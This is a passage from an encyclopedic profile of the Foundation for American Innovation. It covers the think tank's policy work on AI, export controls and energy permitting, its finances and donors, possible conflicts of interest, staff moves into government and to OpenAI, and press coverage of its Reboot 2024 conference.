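FAI opposed the administration more directly in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a case against the renamed Defense Department. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (2026), its general counsel, Tim Hwang, and research fellow Sam Roland filed a brief supporting Anthropic's emergency request for a stay. They argued that before it can exclude a company from federal contracts on national security grounds, the government must follow the process Congress has set. Even someone who disliked Anthropic's politics could accept this narrow argument. Graves and his colleague Max Bodach went further in a commentary, "Blacklisting Anthropic Weakens U.S. AI Leadership".

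This required some independence, since FAI had friends in the administration, but FAI also had a stake in the matter. It lists several frontier AI companies among the sponsors of its 2025 gala, and Hwang had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a copyright case that year.

In mid-2026 FAI set up Frontier Legal Defense under Hwang. The project would defend AI and other new technologies against "government overreach and novel legal threats" while keeping them aligned with the national interest. Those aims may conflict, since the government said it was acting for national security in the Anthropic case. Hwang would have to decide whose view of the national interest to defend.

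FAI's scholars did support compulsory rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA. Graves, Ball and senior fellow Josh Wentzel organised an open letter asking Congress to make these companies screen their orders and keep records. The heads of major AI companies signed it. The letter warned that AI could give would-be attackers the knowledge they had lacked to obtain biological weapons, which makes it more important to control the physical materials. The case for screening is strong, though the letter was probably easy for AI executives to sign because the new duties would fall on another industry.

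### Hammond and Ball on export controls

Export controls, the government's limits on selling sensitive goods abroad, show how far FAI's experts differ under the open voice policy. Hammond has consistently supported strong controls. In 2023 he asked Congress to fund the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. In *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing*, published in The American Conservative in November 2025, he urged the White House to keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China.

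Later that month Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, testified to a House subcommittee about chipmaking equipment, saying that he was giving his own views and not FAI's. According to FAI's summary of the testimony, American controls on this equipment had imposed substantial costs on domestic firms while doing little to slow China. In 2026, by contrast, Hammond and research fellow Daniel King endorsed the MATCH Act, a bill to change and extend those controls. Tech Policy Press' *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* says the bill would move away from the current system of restricting particular entities.

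Ball and Hammond disagree less than it first appears. Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025) reported that Ball thought the United States had successfully kept the most advanced chips from China, the policy Hammond was defending. Ball proposed reforms on equipment. Other witnesses at the hearing complained that allied countries' controls were too weak, and the MATCH Act, whose full title begins "Multilateral Alignment", is meant to address that problem. If American toolmakers are losing sales to foreign rivals, the bill might also address part of Ball's complaint. Their disagreement is a weaker test of the open voice policy than a fellow's support for selling Blackwell chips to China would be.

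### Energy and permitting

Thomas Hochman joined FAI in the third quarter of 2023 as a research associate, to help with papers and podcasts. In a paper that year, he argued that the Clean Air Act had become a serious obstacle to building semiconductor plants. Two members of Congress cited the paper in a letter to the governor of New York. By the end of 2024, Hochman was director of infrastructure.

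His main project was the State Permitting Playbook, a state legislators' guide to the approvals that construction and energy projects need. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update, Q4 2024* (2024) says that the playbook examined how 32 states applied four major environmental laws and recommended changes for each state. An accompanying scorecard gave the states letter grades.

FAI's best evidence of influence comes from Utah. Hochman testified for House Bill 85, which expanded the use of flexible air permits and plantwide emissions limits. Under a plantwide limit, a company can change its equipment without a new permit each time, as long as total emissions stay below a cap. Governor Spencer Cox signed the bill in early 2025. FAI reported that Cox had also issued an executive order that "drew directly" from the Playbook, and that a state representative, Tyler Clancy, had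 thanked Hochman by name for his help. Although we know of the thanks through FAI, they at least link a particular scholar to a particular bill. FAI's estimate that the law would save "tens of thousands of years of permitting time" within a decade is harder to believe. The figure presumably adds up the waiting times for many permits, but FAI's update gave no calculation.

The federal example is much weaker. In an article in early January 2025, Hochman called for an executive order to rescind the White House's rules under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. Trump issued such an order on his first day back in office. New administrations usually prepare their first-day orders well in advance, so an article published a couple of weeks earlier is unlikely to have prompted it.

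#### Power for data centres

AI made the energy programme's work more urgent, because data centres need large amounts of electricity at all hours and new power plants and transmission lines can wait years for permits. In late 2024 Hochman wrote a memo on the rules that slow the building of gas generation beside data centres, and Hammond wrote one on using federal land for AI computing. Hochman expanded the argument in the 2025 paper "Building Baseload", which presented permitting reform as necessary for the AI industry to succeed.

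The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included faster permits for data centres, access to federal land and stronger export controls on chips, all of which FAI's scholars had recommended. FAI may have influenced the plan, since Hammond and a colleague had submitted comments for it and Ball, a non-resident fellow at FAI earlier that year, helped write it at the White House. However, the overlap does not show which ideas came from FAI.

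In 2026, Roland and King argued that the electricity grid could not keep up with data centres and that slow permitting would drive new ones to generate their own power. This "behind-the-meter" power can be available sooner than a grid connection, but it raises the question of who pays for shared equipment. King had already proposed state reforms that would allow such generation without shifting costs to other customers, and he told Wisconsin legislators that those who benefited from new construction should pay for it.

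FAI also campaigned for nuclear energy as a source of constant power. In Illinois, senior fellow Emmet Penney led its work with local activists to repeal the state's decades-old nuclear moratorium, and the legislature voted for repeal in October 2025 after several failed attempts. Roland testified for a similar repeal in New Jersey, which succeeded in 2026. By FAI's own account, he was "a key player" and worked with the governor's office to identify supporters.

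FAI's energy team opposed House Republicans when they threatened these projects. In 2025 a House budget proposal would have effectively defunded the Energy Department's loan office, and Hochman organised coalition letters defending its loans, as well as tax credits for nuclear, geothermal and hydroelectric power. The New York Times covered the letters. FAI said it had helped secure $1 billion for the office and preserve the credits, though it was only one member of the coalition.

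Roland's other project was a public website where applicants could track their permits. He argued that states could adopt a simple, cheap design rather than each invent their own. According to FAI, Tennessee's agencies adopted large parts of his framework directly, and New Jersey did so by executive order. In mid-2026 New Jersey began taking applications for a trial with up to ten energy, commercial and apartment projects.

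## Offices, staff, funding and criticism, 2023–2026

Revenue fell in 2022 and again in 2023, the year of the name change, according to ProPublica's *The Foundation For American Innovation*, a page that compiles the organisation's Form 990 tax filings. FAI took in about $700,000 less in 2023 than Lincoln Network had in 2021. Revenue grew again in 2024 and very fast in 2025.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Salaries and wages |
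|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $4.38 million | $3.28 million | $1.75 million |
| 2022 | $3.93 million | $4.35 million | $2.05 million |
| 2023 | $3.68 million | $3.36 million | $1.60 million |
| 2024 | $5.15 million | $3.72 million | $1.89 million |
| 2025 | about $20 million (unaudited) | – | – |

The last figure comes from *FAI's 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown*, a review the foundation published in January 2026. It describes a rise from just over $500,000 in the first operating year to $5 million in 2024, then a fourfold increase in 2025. The filings support the figures up to 2024, but the review omits the two years of decline. Some of the 2025 money may be for later years, because American charities usually record a multi-year grant in full when they win it.

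The wage bill fell by more than a fifth in 2023 and was still below its 2022 level in 2024, so the staff probably shrank around the time of the name change. Samuel Hammond earned $255,126 in 2024, about $400 more than Zach Graves, the executive director.

At the end of 2025 the Foundation for American Innovation told supporters that its headcount had "nearly tripled" during the year. Graves, who became president and chief executive that year, wrote that "the scrappy outsider phase is over". By January 2026 FAI had more than 30 full-time employees and 27 non-resident fellows, which implies a staff of about a dozen a year earlier. The headcount claim is plausible, since FAI's quarterly updates for 2025 list roughly 20 recruits besides the non-resident fellows.

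### From a mailbox to Capitol Hill

FAI's San Francisco address appears to have been a private mailbox. In 2025 the foundation asked donors to post cheques to 2443 Fillmore Street, #380-3386, and its 2026 website gives the number as "PMB 380-3386", using the usual abbreviation for a private mailbox. Meanwhile, it held happy hours at what its *Quarterly Update Q1 2025* (2025) called "our office penthouse in DC".

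In early 2026 Graves announced that "a bigger team needs a bigger office". By midyear, the Foundation for American Innovation had moved from another Washington office to a new headquarters on Capitol Hill, at 408 C Street NE. FAI still said in January 2026 that it operated from both San Francisco and Washington, and it kept the Fillmore Street mailbox.

#### FAI Action

In March 2026 FAI launched FAI Action, a sister organisation for energy and AI policy. FAI is a 501(c)(3) charity, so donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it could lose its tax exemption if lobbying became a substantial part of its work. FAI Action is a 501(c)(4), which may lobby freely but cannot offer donors the same deduction. This arrangement means FAI can publish research on a bill while FAI Action lobbies Congress to pass it.

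According to the Foundation for American Innovation, speakers at the launch party included Representative Josh Harder and Greg Beard, director of the federal Office of Energy Dominance Financing. Harder had introduced the FREEDOM Act, a bipartisan permitting bill to which FAI said its own work had contributed.

FAI Action's early lobbying was modest. Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*, a critical profile by a group that monitors corporate influence on government, reports that FAI Action paid the firm Mission Strategies $40,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The firm lobbied Congress on permitting reform and restrictions on federal support. By comparison, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on lobbying in the first half of the year.

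#### The end of Labs as a product team

FAI's software team lost its main product, the school-finding website Schoolahoop, just before the rest of the organisation began to grow. FAI reported that the site's user growth exceeded 2,000 per cent in 2023 and said it had helped over 500,000 children, though it did not explain how it counted them. *Quarterly Update Q3 2024* (2024) announced that Schoolahoop would become independent later that year. Brandon Detweiler, the long-serving head of product, was leading Schoolahoop, and Joey Livingston, an engineer, became acting head of Labs.

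By early 2025 FAI's quarterly updates no longer had a section on Labs. FAI still builds software, and it hired a staff engineer in 2026, but its recent tools mostly serve its policy campaigns, unlike Schoolahoop, which was a service for parents. That spring its governance team launched a satirical website that counts the days since a federal agency last advertised for an "IT specialist", a job title the government had told agencies to stop using.

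### The rewritten mission

In 2023 the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) said it developed "technology, talent, and ideas that support a better, freer, and more abundant future". It now says that it "champions the technology, talent, and ideas essential to American prosperity, security, and flourishing". "Champions" fits better than "develops" for an organisation that has given up its main software product. The new wording also drops "freer" and adds "American" and "security".

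Smaller edits suggest the same change. In its 2024 tax filing, as reproduced by Grantable, a website about grants, FAI described its politics as that of "builders, hackers, and founders". The current statement replaces "founders" with "scholars", which fits a staff made up largely of researchers.

FAI has also reorganised its work by subject. The three teams of 2023 were Research, Labs and Network, each named for a kind of activity. An undated earlier version of the current statement, on the website of an FAI podcast, lists seven policy fields, and the Foundation for American Innovation has since cut them to five:

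- technology and statecraft
- frontier artificial intelligence
- governance futurism
- energy and infrastructure
- science and innovation

Education is missing from the shorter list, although senior fellow Dan Lips still writes about it. Defence and national security no longer has its own heading either, but much of that work fits under "technology and statecraft".

FAI has also changed its account of its own past. It previously said only that it was "established in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs". Its current page adds that it was "refounded in 2023 as FAI", although its 2023 announcement had promised that "our mission continues". FAI was not legally refounded, since the tax filings from 2015 to 2024 are those of a single organisation. "Refounded" is a fairer description of how much FAI has changed, but the money and most of the staff arrived in 2025 rather than 2023.

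### Who pays for FAI

Foundations and other non-profits gave 56 per cent of FAI's money in 2025, companies and venture capital firms 31 per cent, and individuals 13 per cent. The corporate share was 9 per cent in 2018. If FAI's revenue in 2025 was about $20 million, businesses gave roughly $6 million, more than its entire income in 2024.

More than 150 donors gave to FAI in 2025. The median gift was $25,000 and the average was $145,000, so a small number of large gifts must have supplied much of the total. FAI names many of its donors but does not say how much each gave, and some individual supporters are anonymous.

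The conservative and libertarian funders include the Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation, the Sarah Scaife Foundation, the Searle Freedom Trust and Stand Together Trust, which is part of Charles Koch's philanthropic network. Another, DonorsTrust, passes on money from conservative and libertarian donors whom it does not have to identify.

Other funders come from outside the right, and several have paid for the work on Congress and government that Graves began. The Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* records a two-year grant of $1.7 million, made in 2025, for a project on the future of the federal government. The grant equals a third of FAI's 2024 revenue. The Hewlett Foundation gave $150,000 in general support in October 2023 and $165,000 for *The Realignment* podcast in June 2024. It has also made a two-year general grant under its programme on the legislative branch.

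Giving Green, which recommends climate charities to donors, planned a grant for FAI's permitting work because easier permits would help clean energy too. It valued FAI's knowledge of Congress and "Republican political dynamics", which environmental groups often lack.

FAI's supporters also disagree about AI. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have both spent heavily on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. FAI names them on the same page as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has fought many proposals to regulate AI. FAI lists companies that support its research together with those that sponsor its events, so some may have sponsored only a gala.

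### The conflict of interest

FAI's scholars advise the government on how to treat companies that help pay for FAI. They have argued that developers need clear legal room to train AI models on copyrighted works, and in 2025 FAI noted with satisfaction that leading AI companies had made similar arguments to the government. In 2026 FAI was also one of three outside organisations that worked with Anthropic on a review of how its models handle political conversation. FAI backed Anthropic in court during the same few months.

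Energy raises the same problem. FAI's corporate supporters include the nuclear developer Oklo, the solar manufacturer First Solar and the geothermal company Zanskar, and its energy team has defended tax credits for nuclear and geothermal power and for American manufacturing. Energy companies also helped sponsor the November 2025 gala, where the energy secretary and the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission spoke. The worry is that FAI will hire and promote people whose sincere views suit its funders. None of this shows that a donor bought a position. There are respectable arguments for each of these policies, and FAI's scholars had made some of them before its funding grew.

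FAI's gift policy does little to address this. The policy bars money from foreign governments and from entities with substantial ties to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, and it names TikTok, Huawei, Tencent and DJI. This protects FAI's credibility when it writes about Chinese technology, but the policy does not restrict gifts from American companies, which have the most at stake in FAI's work on AI.

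The open voice policy is a better answer, because the organisation seldom takes institutional positions that a donor could buy. But managers still control hiring and budgets, which matter more over time than any single article.

FAI can also point to work that must have annoyed some of its supporters. Five of the 11 companies in Luke Hogg's China scorecards are on FAI's list of corporate supporters: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Hogg and Lars Erik Schönander had earlier published an article headlined "Microsoft Aided an Adversary's AI Ambitions". In 2025 senior fellow Evan Swarztrauber organised coalition letters supporting Gail Slater's nomination to lead the Justice Department's antitrust division and more funding for the division.

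The scorecards are good evidence that corporate funding does not stop FAI from criticizing its donors. The antitrust letters are weaker evidence, since FAI's supporters also include Yelp and DuckDuckGo, long-standing critics of Google that would presumably welcome tougher enforcement. Neither example involves Anthropic or OpenAI, and a comparably harsh FAI report on one of those companies would be more reassuring.

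### Moves into government and OpenAI

When President Trump nominated former board member Michael Kratsios to lead the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Graves organised a coalition letter urging the Senate to confirm him. According to the Revolving Door Project, Kratsios later arranged a job at the office for Dean Ball, who had been a non-resident senior fellow at FAI since 2024. Ball worked there from April to August 2025, then returned to FAI as a senior fellow.

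The watchdog lists several other people with FAI connections in the second Trump administration. Alexei Bulazel, a former non-resident fellow, became senior director for cyber at the National Security Council, and Jon Askonas joined the State Department's policy planning staff. Some had only slight connections, such as Seth Newkirk, who had just taken part in FAI's Policy Hackers fellowship. Sophia Brown-Heidenreich's move bears most directly on FAI's work. She went from directing its AI policy team to advising the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the office central to Ball's plan for voluntary testing.

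In June 2026 Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would lead a new team, Strategic Futures, and work on the company's AI policy and internal governance. He called the frontier lab "a new kind of institution under the sun" and said he wanted to help shape it.

The Next Web (2026) thought that OpenAI's hiring of Dean Ball, a main author of the government's AI plan, blurred the line "between writing the rules and benefiting from them", though it acknowledged that he was a frequent critic of AI companies. FAI did not share this concern. It said in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) that he would remain a non-resident senior fellow, making the move "closer to an expansion of our relationship than an exit". That arrangement adds to any concern about conflicts of interest, because Ball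 now works for an FAI donor while keeping an FAI title. Both facts are relevant to readers of anything he writes under that title.

Laurent Crenshaw had replaced co-founder Garrett Johnson as FAI's chairman by November 2025. FAI's staff page for Max Bodach links to a July 2026 announcement that Emmet Penney would replace Thomas Hochman as leader of the energy programme.

### Reboot 2024 and FAI's reputation

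FAI brought Reboot back to San Francisco for its tenth anniversary, with a gala on 4 September 2024 and a conference the next day. Kevin Roberts, president of the Heritage Foundation, was an unannounced guest. He defended Project 2025 on stage. This was Heritage's detailed plan for the next Republican administration, which Donald Trump had publicly disowned while running for president. The San Francisco Chronicle reported that Roberts promised a "Project 2028" if Kamala Harris won the election, as quoted in *Heritage Foundation President Kevin Roberts says his group will release*, a post by the progressive watchdog Media Matters.

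Gazetteer SF's *Reboot 2024 promised a ‘New Reality.’ It was mostly conservative bluster* (2024) is the most detailed hostile account. Its reporter complained of "softball questions from moderators" who agreed with their guests, and of speakers who blamed liberalism and regulation for most of the country's problems. Roberts told the audience that conservatives and technology enthusiasts were "kindred spirits". The reporter did credit the organisers with attracting influential people, including the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. The Nerd Reich's *Reboot* (2024), a post on a blog that opposes the tech right, criticised the conference website for listing many of the top funders as "anonymous".

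City Journal (2024) was much kinder, praising the organisers for bringing conservatives to San Francisco and reporting that a planned protest had attracted almost nobody. But City Journal belongs to the Manhattan Institute, whose president, Reihan Salam, spoke at Reboot and had joined FAI's board that April. The article mentions that he spoke but not that he was on the board. FAI's own write-up names several of the main speakers but omits Roberts.

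Heritage was one of the conference's main sponsors, and Heritage Foundation's *Project 2025 Reaches 100 Coalition Partners* (2024) lists FAI among the 100 groups on the project's advisory board. Membership does not mean that FAI's staff endorsed everything in the plan, which ran to more than 900 pages and also covered abortion and mass deportation. But FAI joined as an organisation, rather than through an individual scholar, which is hard to reconcile with the open voice policy.

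Business and technology journalists paid more attention to FAI's influence. In 2025 Inc. magazine published a profile headlined "Meet the Rave-Throwing Think Tank Shaping the Tech Right", which FAI's *Quarterly Update Q3 2025* (2025) called a suitable title. The Information, a technology news site, had already included FAI in its list of "The Most Important Think Tanks for Tech to Know". Julia Black's article treated Heritage and the Brookings Institution as the old guard and described a newer group of think tanks, many with "direct ties to tech through funding and board members". FAI cited the list as recognition of its work, but its critics object to the kind of ties Black described.
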